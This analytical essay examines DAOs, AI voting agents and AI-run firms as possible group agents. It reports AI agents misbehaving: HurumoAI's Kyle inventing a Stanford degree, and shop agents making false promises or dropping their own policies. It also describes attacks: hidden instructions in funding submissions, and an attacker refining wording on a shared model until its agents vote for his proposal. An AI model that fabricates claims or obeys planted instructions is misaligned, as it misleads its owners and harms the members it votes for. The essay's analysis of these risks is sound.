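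*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of an AI voter so far, gave an agent 3,383 proposals that eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum, had already voted on. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, it read the text, measured the mood of the forum discussion, looked up similar past proposals and checked how the vote was going. It then had to pick the option that would do most for the DAO's long-term growth.

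The agent chose the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. Most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94 percent of the voting power on average. The results vary a lot by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Number | Humans chose the winner | AI chose the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
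| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The human figure of 76.6 percent is an average over voters, so someone who voted five times counts as much as someone who voted hundreds of times. If voters are weighted by their number of proposals, the figure is about 88 percent. The agent's lead over humans is therefore 16 percentage points by the first method and about 4 by the second.

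In the 156 closest votes, where the winning option had no more than 60 percent of the voting power, the agent picked the winner 54.2 percent of the time. In those with two options, it did so 58.1 percent of the time, not much better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent agreed with 67 percent of individual voters in the close votes, but those voters held only 45 percent of the voting power, so its choices were closer to those of most voters than to those of the large holders.

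The agent still matched 91.7 percent of the results when the researchers hid the running count and the discussion, so the count was not the main reason for its success. However, all the votes were public, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data.

Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the agent's choices were good for the DAOs. Among changes put to a two-option vote, the token's price rose after 46 percent of those the agent supported and 46 percent of those the voters adopted. This is weak evidence about the agent's judgement, because the agent and the voters almost always made the same choice. A token's price over a few days is also a poor measure of a decision about, say, security.

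*Toward Web 4.0* takes the experiment as a sign that current models can already approximate the median voter. That is a fair conclusion for routine proposals, which the median voter approves. But no one was trying to deceive the agent, and it read only the text of the proposals, not the code they would run. At Beanstalk, it would have read about a donation to Ukraine and missed the malicious code.

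### Buterin's personal agents

In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each member of a DAO a personal AI voter. He sees a shortage of attention as the main obstacle to good decisions, according to Yellow's *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*. A large DAO votes on thousands of technical and financial questions, and members who cannot study them all hand their votes to big delegates.

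Under the proposal, a member's agent would learn her views from her past messages and stated values and vote privately on her behalf. If the question was important and the agent could not tell what she wanted, it would explain the background and ask her, MEXC reports. For example, the accounting-software DAO's members might never hear about a routine server bill, but would get a message about a plan to start charging users.

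Buterin does not want a single AI to make the decisions. In September 2025 he warned that if a project used one model to allocate its funding, applicants would hide instructions in their submissions telling the model to give them all the money. He preferred an open market in which anyone could offer a model and a human jury could check its answers.

The *DAO-AI* experiment did not test personal agents, which should be judged by how often they agree with their owners. If seven of ten members favour a proposal and three oppose it, but each member's agent imitates the typical voter, the vote would be ten to none. All ten agents would pick the winning side, but three would misrepresent their owners.

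Arbitrum's forum has hosted a proposal for personal voting agents since 2024. A live trial of personal agents took place outside DAOs in June 2026, at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary village in Northern California. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organizers gave participants agents to see how the agents would affect community life.

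Some critics agree with Buterin about the problem but want people to keep voting themselves. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* argues for secret ballots cast by humans and promotes its own voting system. Secret ballots would protect voters from pressure but would not give them more time to read proposals.

### Turnout and the supplier of the model

Personal agents would almost certainly raise turnout, since an agent can vote on every proposal with little effort. This could also make a takeover more expensive. Holders of about 650,000 of the accounting-software DAO's ten million tokens usually vote, so an attacker with 700,000 can win. If agents voted another 3 million tokens and all recognised the attack, the attacker would need more than 3.65 million.

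But if those agents all ran on the same model, the attacker could try different wordings on his own copy until he found one it would vote for. The agents would then cast 3 million votes for his proposal against 650,000, and he would need only the 100,000 tokens required to submit it, so the DAO would have been safer with its usual low turnout.

Agents that run on the same model can also vote alike without an attacker. Fortune (2026) describes 15-day simulations of small societies whose members were all AI agents. The agents running on Claude cast 332 votes in favour of 58 proposals, an approval rate of 98 percent. Those running on Gemini or Grok agreed with each other about 55 to 85 percent of the time, and a society with a mixture of models disagreed the most. These agents had no human owners to represent, so personal agents might differ more. But when an owner has never expressed an opinion,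 as will often be the case with a question about loan terms, the agent will probably vote as its model is inclined to.

Whoever chooses the model therefore gains influence, even without intending to. Most members would probably use the default agent on the DAO's main voting website. The company behind the website could then change thousands of people's votes by switching models or rewording the agent's instructions. At Aave, the company that controlled the website was also a party to the DAO's disputes.

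Members could reduce this risk by choosing different models and running them on their own computers, but that takes attention that Buterin says they lack. Private voting would make the problem harder to spot, because outsiders could not check whether agents using the same model had voted alike.

Personal agents would also do little to reduce the power of large holders, who would keep all their votes. The agents could take power away from delegates who represent many small holders. But at Compound and Uniswap, most delegates mainly represented one large holder, who would have no reason to switch to an agent. AI voters could fix low turnout, but they would also make the DAO dependent on the model's supplier.

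### ai16z: an investment fund with an AI in charge

Shaw Walters launched ai16z on the Solana blockchain in October 2024. The name played on a16z, the short name of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The project's central AI agent, Marc AIndreessen, was named after the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the project presented the agent as the core decision-maker for its investments.

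The agent was supposed to trade on tips from the fund's token holders. It would record how much money it would have made by following each person's advice, and give more weight to people whose tips had done well and to those who held more tokens. The project called this a "virtual marketplace of trust". Its obvious weakness was that someone could earn a good record by recommending an obscure token and pushing up its price with a small purchase. The fund could never have made the recorded profit, because buying in any quantity would have moved the price. Once the agent trusted that person, they could recommend a token they wanted to sell.

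At launch, the agent did not trade on its own. According to a project FAQ quoted by IQ.wiki, it would do so "in the near future", with human intervention "minimized". The longer-term plan in ElizaOS (2024), the project's news page, was to run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. If the agent's private key is instead stored on the founder's server, the founder can spend the money without the agent's approval.

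Buyers valued the fund ai16z far above its holdings. It held about $1 million, mostly in tokens of another of Walters' AI projects, according to Coinlive. After Marc Andreessen joked about the project on X, the fund's market value reached $96.6 million, as reported in The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million*. It peaked at over $2.6 billion on 2 January 2025. ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* advertised "the first DAO led by AI agents", with more than $25 million under management, roughly a hundredth of the token's peak market value.

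People made the decisions that mattered most to holders. In January 2025 Walters renamed the project ElizaOS after Andreessen Horowitz objected to the old name. In late 2025 the project replaced the 1.1 billion old tokens with 11 billion new ones. A later lawsuit, summarised in ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*, alleged that only 60 percent of the new tokens went to existing holders and the rest to insiders. If so, a holder with 1 percent of the old tokens received 0.6 percent of the new ones.

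The lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in New York in April 2026, also alleged that the autonomous agent was a sham and that Walters and other insiders had been in control. It cited a Protos report from October 2024, the month of the launch, that said humans were operating the agent. In a later update, a developer replied that the claims had no merit and that the team had code to prove it had built everything it promised (ElizaOS, 2026).

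ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* states that ElizaOS uses agents to trade automatically, but it remains unclear whether the agent ever picked an investment without human help. The code would be good evidence that the software existed, but only a record of each trade and what triggered it could show who chose the fund's investments.

In August 2026 Walters announced that the team had settled by handing over the remaining treasury and its other funds, so no court decided the question. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said the team could not afford to fight it. He also declared the token dead and said the foundation was winding down. He kept the software, which he owned. According to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*, the tokens were by then worth about $305,000 in total. Holders had bought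 a share in a fund run by an AI, but Walters and the lawyers decided what happened to the money when it failed.

### AgentCity: rules written by agents

AgentCity is a design for an economy in which AI agents with different owners work together. It gives agents a much larger role than ai16z did. The agents write the working rules, smart contracts enforce them, and people judge disputes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes NetX, a platform for AI agents whose architecture divides powers in the same way.

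People write the basic rules and the voting procedure, and the agents cannot change either. Within those limits, the agents decide how to divide up a job:

1. At least five agents sponsor a plan that splits the job into tasks, each with a budget, a deadline and a quality standard.
2. The agents take a straw poll and then discuss the plan and its rivals for up to three rounds.
3. Each agent ranks all the plans. At least 60 percent of agents must take part, and the plan that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins.
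4. A program rejects the winning plan if it breaks the basic rules, for example by exceeding the budget.
5. A clerk agent enters the plan's terms into a ready-made smart contract, and a program checks that they match what the agents approved.

Every agent has one vote, however much money its owner has. Owners must pay a deposit for each agent, which discourages them from registering hundreds to gain votes.

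Agents then bid for the tasks. The contract gives each bid a score:

score = 0.6 × (reputation × fit with the task) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose a task has a budget of $100 and two agents each have a fit score of 0.8. An experienced agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $80 and scores 0.512. A new agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it scores only 0.48 even if it bids $40, and it would have to bid less than $32 to win. This scoring protects buyers from cheap, unreliable work, but it makes it hard for newcomers to build a reputation.

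If an agent misbehaves, a panel of people can freeze it and take its owner's deposit. The designers hope that owners who stand to lose money will keep their agents honest, and that honest agents will make the economy honest. The clerk agents are an exception, because the designers assume they can be trusted. The system also depends on people to keep it solvent. With the default settings, its treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700.

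The design is meant to detect secret voting blocs by flagging agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. This works best if honest agents rank plans independently. Agents on the same model may produce similar rankings without colluding, so the test could lead to accusations against innocent owners. Relaxing the test to avoid this could leave real blocs undetected. The designers recommend using models from several suppliers, mainly because one corrupted model could otherwise affect every agent.

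AgentCity is far from a working institution. When its designers published it, they had run only small pilots with five agents and imitation contracts instead of real ones on a blockchain. They planned a main experiment in which 200 agents would manage a shared pool of resources for 200 rounds, and a second experiment with up to 1,000 agents. They listed 23 predictions in advance, along with the results that would refute them, but had no results yet. In the main experiment, a program with fixed rules would stand in for the human judges, so even a success would not show how well real people could police hundreds of agents.

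## Whether any of these organizations was a group agent

News reports said that Arbitrum froze stolen ether and that MakerDAO refused to compensate its borrowers, as though each organization had made the decision itself. That could be literally true if the organizations were group agents, with beliefs and goals of their own, or it could be shorthand for what a few people did. The difference matters to outsiders, who want to know whether an organization will keep to its decisions after those people leave.

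In a DAO, the agent could be the code alone, the token holders as a group, the founding company or emergency council, or all three together. To count as an agent under List and Pettit's conditions, a candidate must represent how things are, have goals, and act on both with reasonable consistency.

### The code

At first sight, MakerDAO's contracts meet these conditions. They store a price for ether, require minimum collateral for every loan, and auction the collateral of loans that fall below that minimum.

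But a thermostat does much the same. It registers the temperature, has a setting of 20 degrees and turns on the heating when the room is colder, yet few people would call it an agent. List and Pettit can reply that agents may be very simple, like Pettit's robot that sets bottles upright. The robot can handle a wider range of circumstances than the thermostat. It changes its grip for a wide bottle, while a thermostat in a room with an open window just keeps heating.

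MakerDAO's auctions were closer to the thermostat. In March 2020 the contracts sold 50 ether for nothing in one auction after another, just as they would have sold it for 5,650 Dai. Nothing in the code detected that the sales were failing and held back the next lot, and this is the reason to doubt that the system was an agent. The outdated price of ether is not such a reason, since agents can have false beliefs. The code could fall back on selling new MKR to cover the shortfall, which made it only slightly more flexible than a thermostat.

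Terra's exchange contract is an even weaker candidate. Its formula for issuing Luna included the price of Luna but not the market price of TerraUSD, so the contract would have issued the same amount of Luna for each TerraUSD redeemed whether TerraUSD traded at a dollar or at 20 cents. The one-dollar price was the designers' goal, and they expected profit-seeking traders to achieve it.

An agent doesn't need to be able to change its goals, and Pettit's robot can't. But an agent should be able to try something else when its method fails. Terra's contract kept issuing Luna even though each new token made the next redemption more damaging, until the validators halted the chain. Every program has a goal if a goal is only a description of what the code does, so we can't show that the contract was an agent by saying that its goal was to pay a dollar's worth of Luna for each TerraUSD and that it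 succeeded to the end.

### The token holders

Token holders are people with beliefs and goals, but it is hard to combine these into the beliefs and goals of a group. Suppose a DAO takes in $1 million a year in fees and spends $900,000. It could cut its fees by $100,000 or fund a $100,000 grants programme and still balance its budget, but not if it did both. Three holders vote on each of three proposals, which are to cut the fees, to fund the grants and to balance the budget.

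| | Cut the fee | Fund the programme | Balance the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| Result if each has 100 tokens | yes, 200 to 100 | yes, 200 to 100 | yes, 200 to 100 |
| Result if B has 200 tokens and the others 50 each | no, 200 to 100 | yes, 250 to 50 | yes, 250 to 50 |

Each holder is consistent. C, for example, wants to spend more and earn less, and accepts a deficit. But when the holders have equal numbers of tokens, they approve three proposals that cannot all be carried out.

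A contract can execute the fee cut and the grant, but it can enforce "balance the budget" only if somebody has programmed a rule against deficits. Without such a rule, the DAO runs a deficit of $100,000 that two of its three holders voted against. If the rule exists, the contract executes whichever of the fee cut and the grant reaches it first and blocks the other, so the order of execution determines the DAO's policy.

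If B acquires 200 of the 300 tokens, the contradiction disappears, but only because the results are now B's own answers. List and Pettit proved that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. Shussett, in *Group Agency*, an encyclopedia entry, names four conditions, at least one of which a group has to relax:

- universal domain, which allows members to hold any consistent set of views;
- collective rationality, which requires the group's views to be consistent too;
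- anonymity, which gives every member the same weight;
- systematicity, which settles each question by the members' views on that question alone, and all questions in the same way.

B's majority relaxes anonymity. Token voting treats all tokens alike, but not all people.

Consistency of this sort is not evidence of a group agent. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) reports that Pettit uses the term "redundant realism" for theories, like Hobbes's, in which a group acts through whoever it authorizes to speak for it. He calls them redundant because such a group can be fully described by talking about individuals. The same is true of a DAO with a majority holder. In most big DAOs, several large holders share the votes, so the contradiction can return, with three investment funds in place of A, B and C.

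A contradiction between majorities may not be a fault. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Most want the diving, most want to keep the first programme and most want to keep the second. This does not make the viewers irrational, because a different pair forms each majority and the results only reflect their disagreement.

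Unlike the viewers, token holders own a treasury together and have to decide what to do with it, but they don't necessarily share a purpose. In List and Pettit's account, as Townsend sets it out, people jointly intend something when each wants the group to achieve it and intends to do her part because she believes the others will too, and when all of them know this. Some DAO members meet these conditions, but someone who keeps tokens on an exchange and hopes to sell them next month does not, and neither did the attacker who bought BonkDAO's quorum. Shussett notes that List and Pettit think a group agent can sometimes exist without a joint intention, so lacking one doesn't rule out group agency, but something else then has to keep the group's decisions coherent.

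Trading in voting tokens makes it harder for an organization to be a group agent. Compound's holders passed the Golden Boys' proposal on the third attempt, after the group behind it had acquired more tokens. The decision changed because the voters had changed, whereas a person who changed her mind like that would have had a new reason. Listed companies' shareholders also change daily, but a board with its own records and duties keeps the company's plans in place from year to year.

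Pettit's remedy for inconsistency was a straw vote followed by a check against earlier decisions. Uniswap's informal polls and Arbitrum's advisory poll could serve as the straw vote, but they only measure support for one proposal. Someone still has to notice any conflict with an earlier vote and raise it on the forum.

### The company or the council

Companies are the standard example of group agents, so Aave Labs and Offchain Labs probably qualify. Terraform is more doubtful, because Do Kwon had so much control over the company and its foundation that they seem more like one powerful man with helpers than a group with its own views.

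Arbitrum's Security Council is a better candidate for a group agent. Its members share a stated purpose, and they argued for hours before they froze the KelpDAO thieves' ether. The council remains the same body even though elections replace half of its members each year. Shussett cites the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's argument that a group can set up an authority together if its members would otherwise fail to reach their goal. Arbitrum gives roughly this justification for letting the council act without waiting for a seven-week vote to end.

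The council's threshold also protects it from some of the contradictions that trouble token holders. Suppose its 12 members consider three proposals that cannot all be carried out together. Each consistent member rejects at least one, so there are at least 12 rejections, and at least one proposal gets four or more. That proposal has at most eight signatures and fails, because the council needs nine. The protection does not extend to four proposals that conflict only when all four are combined. Each could get three rejections, and all four would pass by nine to three. A high threshold also means that the council will sometimes fail to act, which is tolerable because it is not supposed to act on most days.

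Even if the council is an agent, the DAO that elects it may not be, because one part of an organization can be well run when the whole is not.

### The whole

*Decentralized Autonomous Organizations as Legal Persons* (Lybeck, 2022), a master's thesis in law, applies List and Pettit's account to DAOs and concludes that they qualify as group agents because groups of people govern them to varying degrees. The thesis argues that a smart contract expresses the group's intention because it acts only under conditions the members have chosen.

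This argument is too quick, because Pettit's crowd on the beach also directs its own efforts, and he doesn't count it as a group agent. And if a contract's behaviour expressed the group's intention, the members of The DAO would have intended to pay the attacker repeatedly. Lybeck finds the strict view that code settles everything unsatisfactory, but offers no other way to tell which of a contract's effects the group intended. A better example in the thesis is a DAO whose members vote to pay a contributor for a period of work, because they are deciding about a particular situation. Gandorfer and Micheler, who are more cautious, find that using smart contracts does not determine whether a DAO resembles a contract, a firm or a mixture of the two, so each organization has to be examined separately.

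#### MakerDAO

MakerDAO's response to the crash of March 2020 is the best evidence that a DAO acted as a whole. To keep Dai backed, MKR holders changed the auctions within days, revised one of the changes when it turned out to create a new risk, and bore the cost of the missing Dai, as the rules required. No single component could have done this, because the code could not redesign its auctions, the Foundation needed the holders' votes, and the holders relied on the Foundation's staff to work out what to change.

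A few people on the Foundation's daily calls did most of the thinking, as would also happen at a bank in a crisis. This does not rule out group agency, because, as List stresses, a group agent can act only if some of its members act. It matters more whether the group's earlier commitments guided those few people or whether they were free to do as they liked, and on the backing of Dai, the commitments did guide them.

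MKR holders voted to refund MakerDAO's borrowers, then voted against paying them in a September poll five months later. A person can change her mind too, but Pettit (2023) lists a capacity for commitment among the five elements a group agent must have, and nobody had to explain the reversal on MakerDAO's behalf. The September poll drew only 38 votes, so a change in who voted may fully explain the reversal.

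By February 2025, when the organization was called Sky, the evidence that it was a group agent had weakened. The interests of its founder, Rune Christensen, explain that month's emergency vote about as well as any goal of Sky's, so the vote does not make it necessary, in List's sense, to treat Sky as an agent.

Whether there was a group agent also affects who was to blame for the borrowers' losses. List describes the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a fitting extent. List calls this a responsibility gap and would close it by holding the company itself responsible. MakerDAO's zero bids look similar, since nobody had broken a rule and the code had worked as intended. If MakerDAO as a whole was an agent, the borrowers could at least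 direct their complaint at it.

#### Arbitrum

Arbitrum's council seized the KelpDAO ether, and the members planned what to do with it. When the creditors' claim blocked that plan, the members approved another that a judge had allowed. The group kept its aim of getting rid of the ether but changed its plan when circumstances changed, which is close to what Pettit means by purposive flexibility.

But Aave Labs, an interested party, wrote both plans. The evidence that Arbitrum reasons about its own commitments is even weaker, because the council never explained in its report how the theft met the constitution's test for an emergency.

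A direct test would be whether an organization's decisions stay similar when its people change. Tan and colleagues suggest running exercises like fire drills to measure how DAOs cope with crises, disagreements or the loss of key people. If Arbitrum's council reached similar decisions about the same hypothetical theft after each of two elections, there would be more reason to attribute those decisions to its constitution and precedents. If the decisions depended entirely on who held the keys, describing what Arbitrum wants would add no information beyond a list of the signers.

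### Several roles played by one model

List regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence in which people are the hardware. On his view, brains, electronics and social organizations can all support agency, and he expects new technology to blur the boundaries between them. A DAO already combines people with code. A firm staffed by AI agents goes further by giving them jobs that people used to hold, such as chief executive.

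List also points out that a group's attitudes could not differ unless something about its members differed, whereas an AI system's designers and owners only influence it from outside. Luna's order of more candles for Andon Market didn't express a view held by Andon Labs' staff, although they had set Luna up and could have stopped it.

In Project Vend, Claudius ran the shop and Seymour Cash supervised it. Both used the same underlying model, but for the purpose of running a shop they were two agents. The trained model by itself has no stock list or sales target. Each agent consisted of the model and its own instructions, and Cash sometimes refused Claudius's requests. Having Cash approve or refuse these requests also gave them a simple procedure for reaching joint decisions.

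That is still a poor basis for a group agent, because Cash approved most requests and the people who ran the project could rewrite the procedure at any time. Using more copies would not help much. If A, B and C in the budget example were copies of one model with the same instructions, they would probably give identical answers, and the conflict between majorities would disappear, as it did when B held most of the tokens. But each copy's answers to different proposals can still contradict one another. In the simulated societies that Fortune described, agents running on Claude approved almost everything. A voter with that habit would approve the fee cut, the grants programme and the balanced budget, and the other two copies would do the same.

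HurumoAI was at most five simple agents who worked for its founder, Evan Ratliff. The agents had separate memories and job titles, and one of them, Megan, was reluctant to take over from another, Kyle. But Ratliff could change a prompt to override any view the company formed.

#### What unreliable memory does to belief and intention

Kyle's claim to have a Stanford degree was invented, but it still worked like a belief because Kyle relied on it in later conversations. However, Pettit holds agents to three standards of rationality, which Townsend lists: beliefs should fit the evidence, attitudes should fit one another, and actions should fit the attitudes. Kyle's document undermined the first standard, because it recorded whatever Kyle said and the record then seemed to confirm the statement. The belief about the degree was stable even though it had no connection to the facts.

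Intentions have the opposite problem, because they disappear. Claudius did not keep to its decision to abolish discounts, and Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. An intention has to last until it is time to act, so storing a policy in a file is not enough if nobody reads it.

Human managers forget their policies too, and companies use calendars and auditors to make up for it. A firm can therefore be steadier than any of the people or AI agents who work there. But at Andon Market, the reminder about the policy came from Andon Labs, an ordinary company run by people. The AI manager was an agent with broad abilities and an unreliable memory, and the nearest group agent was Andon Labs, its owner.

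### Rival accounts of agency

These judgements have so far followed List and Pettit's functional approach, in which an entity is an agent if it has states that function as beliefs and goals, whatever it is made of. On the interpretive approach, an entity is an agent if we can make good sense of it by treating it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is whether it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", that is, by assuming that it acts on beliefs and desires. Deborah Tollefsen defends group agency on interpretive grounds. List accepts that successful prediction is good evidence of agency but does not equate the two.

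Terra shows why the distinction matters. In May 2021, someone who treated the system as an agent determined to keep TerraUSD at a dollar would have correctly predicted its recovery. But the coin recovered because Kwon had secretly arranged for Jump Trading to buy it. An interpretivist can answer that one lucky prediction isn't enough to establish agency, and that the same assumption failed badly a year later. Depositors had to decide during that year, though, and knowing what produced the behaviour would have helped them.

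The DAO fails even the interpretive test. Anyone who assumed that its code was trying to share out the fund fairly would have predicted one payment per member, while the attacker predicted many by reading the instructions line by line. AI agents may pass the test too easily because they talk fluently about their plans. Mona's decision to stop ordering food was easier to predict from a wish to avoid waste than from its assigned goal of making a profit.

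Tollefsen also allows that groups may form intentions in different ways. According to Shussett, Tollefsen divides groups into aggregates, whose members merely have something in common; corporate groups, whose structure survives changes of membership; and plural groups, whose members bind themselves to act together. A DAO can contain all three. Customers who keep tokens on an exchange are an aggregate, Arbitrum's council is a corporate group, and the volunteers who drained The DAO's funds to protect them were a plural group.

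#### Sceptics

Seumas Miller denies that groups have intentions. According to Shussett, he uses "intention" only for what a person believes she can bring about by acting alone, and explains joint action as several people each doing their part towards an end they share. This account fits MakerDAO's emergency votes fairly well, as most holders could not have changed the auctions alone but could vote for a change they all wanted. It fits the sale of new MKR less well, because the sale diluted every holder, including those who had voted against the rules or had not voted.

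Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved, and doubts that collective agents are needed in addition to individuals who synchronize their intentions. The argument is strongest for short episodes with a few participants. It is weaker for an organization like Arbitrum, whose rules constrain council members who had no part in writing them.

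Kang (2015) argues in *Can Groups Be Agents?* that List and Pettit face a dilemma. If a group's attitudes are not a function of its members' attitudes, a theory of how to combine votes cannot explain them. If they are, the result is not an attitude the group holds as an agent. The second possibility is easy to believe of token voting, because a contract that adds up 520,000 votes in favour and 130,000 against produces a total, and adding votes does not turn that total into a belief.

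The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but denies that a group's will is a function of its members' views. Shussett explains that, by her standard, a group must deliberate from a single point of view, criticise itself and be able to say why it acted. Few DAOs would meet this standard. When MKR holders refused to pay the borrowers, each voter may have had a reason, but the poll recorded only numbers. Arbitrum's council comes closer because it must publish a report after every emergency action.

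#### Can a group make itself an agent?

Pettit says that group agents are made, not born, and Townsend asks who makes them. To become an agent, a collection of people has to adopt a procedure for reasoning together. But if the group itself adopts the procedure, it must already be an agent. Pettit tries to avoid this problem by starting from individuals who share a purpose and each see that contradictory decisions would defeat it. Townsend accepts that this explains why they feel a need for a procedure, but says it doesn't explain how they could adopt one together. He tentatively suggests that a group's status also depends on other people recognising it and treating it as something that can answer for itself.

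A group needs a procedure for making decisions before it can decide anything, including which procedure to adopt. Arbitrum faced this problem at its start, when the Foundation began to carry out AIP-1, the first governance proposal, before the members had voted on it. DAOs solve the problem by having founders write and publish the procedure before members join. The result can still be a group agent, since an agent can be built by someone else, as a robot is. But founders cannot supply the members' willingness to be bound by the results, which develops only as the group makes decisions and keeps to them.

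Treating a group as an agent can lead its members to think about what it should do as a body. After creditors served legal papers on Arbitrum's DAO and a judge addressed its vote, delegates had to consider what the DAO as a body could safely do. But the creditors had a financial reason to find a defendant, and being treated as an agent does not make a group's decisions consistent.

### A grade for each case

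The grades in the table concern group agency only, so an AI manager that is clearly an agent by itself can still get "none".

| Organization | Best candidate | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Token holders | None | Its members had no procedure for responding to the attack |
| MakerDAO in 2020 | The whole | Partial | It pursued the backing of Dai through several changes of plan, but reversed itself on refunds |
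| Sky in 2025 | The whole | Weak | The founder's interests explain the emergency vote about as well |
| Terra | Terraform | Weak | One man controlled the company and the foundation |
| Beanstalk, Tornado Cash, BonkDAO | Token holders | None during the attacks | The attacker's votes became the group's decision |
| Compound in 2024 | Token holders | Weak | New votes reversed its decision, though it later bargained and added a veto |
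| Arbitrum's council | The council | Strong | It deliberates, outlasts its members and reports on its actions |
| Arbitrum | The whole | Partial | It changed its plan under a court order, but others wrote the plans |
| Aave | Aave Labs | Strong for the company, weak for the DAO | The company chose the timing and text of key votes |
| Ooki DAO | Token holders | Weak | Nobody would speak for it in court |
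| Lido | The whole | Partial | Holders voted to have a company answer the lawsuit |
| Project Vend | Claudius and Cash | Weak | Their joint procedure rarely changed the outcome |
| Andon Market, Stockholm café | Andon Labs | Strong for the owner, none for the shops | Each shop had one AI manager, and the owner supplied what it forgot |
| HurumoAI | The five AI agents | None | Ratliff settled the company's views |
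| ai16z | Shaw Walters' team | Weak | People made the known decisions, and the AI's part is unclear |

MakerDAO's grade is the most debatable. Someone who gives more weight to the failed refund could lower it to weak, while someone who thinks a lender's main commitment is to the holders of its currency could raise it to strong. Arbitrum's grade depends more on what happens next. If its members adopt the standing policy on frozen assets that one delegate asked for, and the council then follows it when most signers would have preferred to act differently, it would be hard to explain that decision by the signers' wishes alone.

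## What the cases imply for institutions staffed by AI

People made nearly all the hard decisions in the organizations described so far, including the ones that claimed to run on code. This does not show that people would stay in charge of an institution whose managers, clerks and auditors were AI agents, because AI agents, unlike a DAO's code, can reason about cases their programmers missed.

### Who decides when the staff can use judgement

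An AI treasurer might have noticed in 2016 that one member of The DAO was claiming the same share over and over, and stopped the payments. The hard fork would then have been unnecessary. AI staff should therefore reduce how often someone has to intervene from outside the rules.

An institution staffed by AI still needs someone other than the AI to settle some disputes, because sometimes the dispute is about the AI's own judgement. When Claudius, an AI running a shop, promised to deliver snacks in a blue blazer, somebody else had to be able to decide whether it was fit for the job, even though it happened to recover by itself. In an automated firm this power belongs to the owner, but others have some of it too. The model's developer can change or withdraw the model, a bank can freeze the account, and a judge can forbid a payment. A firm that ran a freely available model on its own computers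 would depend less on the developer, but it would still need the bank and be subject to the judge.

The owner's power may also be of little use in practice. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI managers to know everything about their company while the shareholders know "roughly nothing". The same problem arises in Hart's coal mine, where ownership did not help if only the manager could run the mine. Shareholders could still dismiss the AI, but they might not know when they should.

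An open network may have no owner to turn to. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organization governs, agents that several organizations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. On the open internet, no single operator can stop a failure that spreads from one platform to the next, and it is unclear who would have the legal right to try.

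Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, tried to measure this gap in OpenClaw, a network of independently run agents. Ruan checked the network for 64 functions, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a lasting society needs, and found at most 19 percent of them. Most of those were technical, and nothing coordinated them. The score depends heavily on the choice of functions, and Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which may have an interest in finding such gaps. But it is clear without a score that nobody is in charge of the network. The inference from the precedents that someone always decides is therefore safe only for institutions with an owner or a recognised governing body.

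### Who answers for what the AI did

The person who can overrule an AI manager may not have been able to foresee what it would do. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that beyond a certain level of autonomy, nobody can divide responsibility properly among the individuals involved. They set four conditions:

- Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
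- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen it.
- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 100 percent.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents form a loop. For example, a shop's owner instructs a buying agent, whose orders affect a pricing agent, whose sales figures lead the owner to change her instructions. Each agent's autonomy is the share of its actions that follow its own policy instead of its supervisor's, multiplied by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If these are 0.8 and 0.875, its autonomy is 0.7. According to the theorem, no one in the loop can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 minus the lowest autonomy in the loop.

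| Lowest autonomy in a loop of three | Largest share each can bear | Largest total | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 150% | none |
| 0.7 | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The threshold is 1 − 1/n for a loop of n members, or about 0.67 for the three members here. More audits help only if they make the agents less autonomous. But if people review the AI's output and the AI doesn't adapt to their response, there is no loop, and the problem doesn't arise at any level of autonomy.

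One step in Tibebu and Shemtaga's argument is doubtful. They reason that someone who knows little about an agent's decisions must give the outcome a low probability. But if deliveries are late nine days out of ten, the owner can predict a late delivery with 90 percent confidence without knowing anything about the buying agent. This limit on prediction is more plausible for rare accidents, which people are also most likely to sue over.

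Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this confirms only the model's internal consistency. They have not measured the autonomy of any real system.

Even if the theorem is right, victims may still have someone to sue. Courts do not always limit liability to what a defendant could foresee. Under the partnership theory in the bZx case, one token holder could owe the entire debt. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves suggest holding groups responsible together. That would compensate victims but might be unfair to the member who pays.

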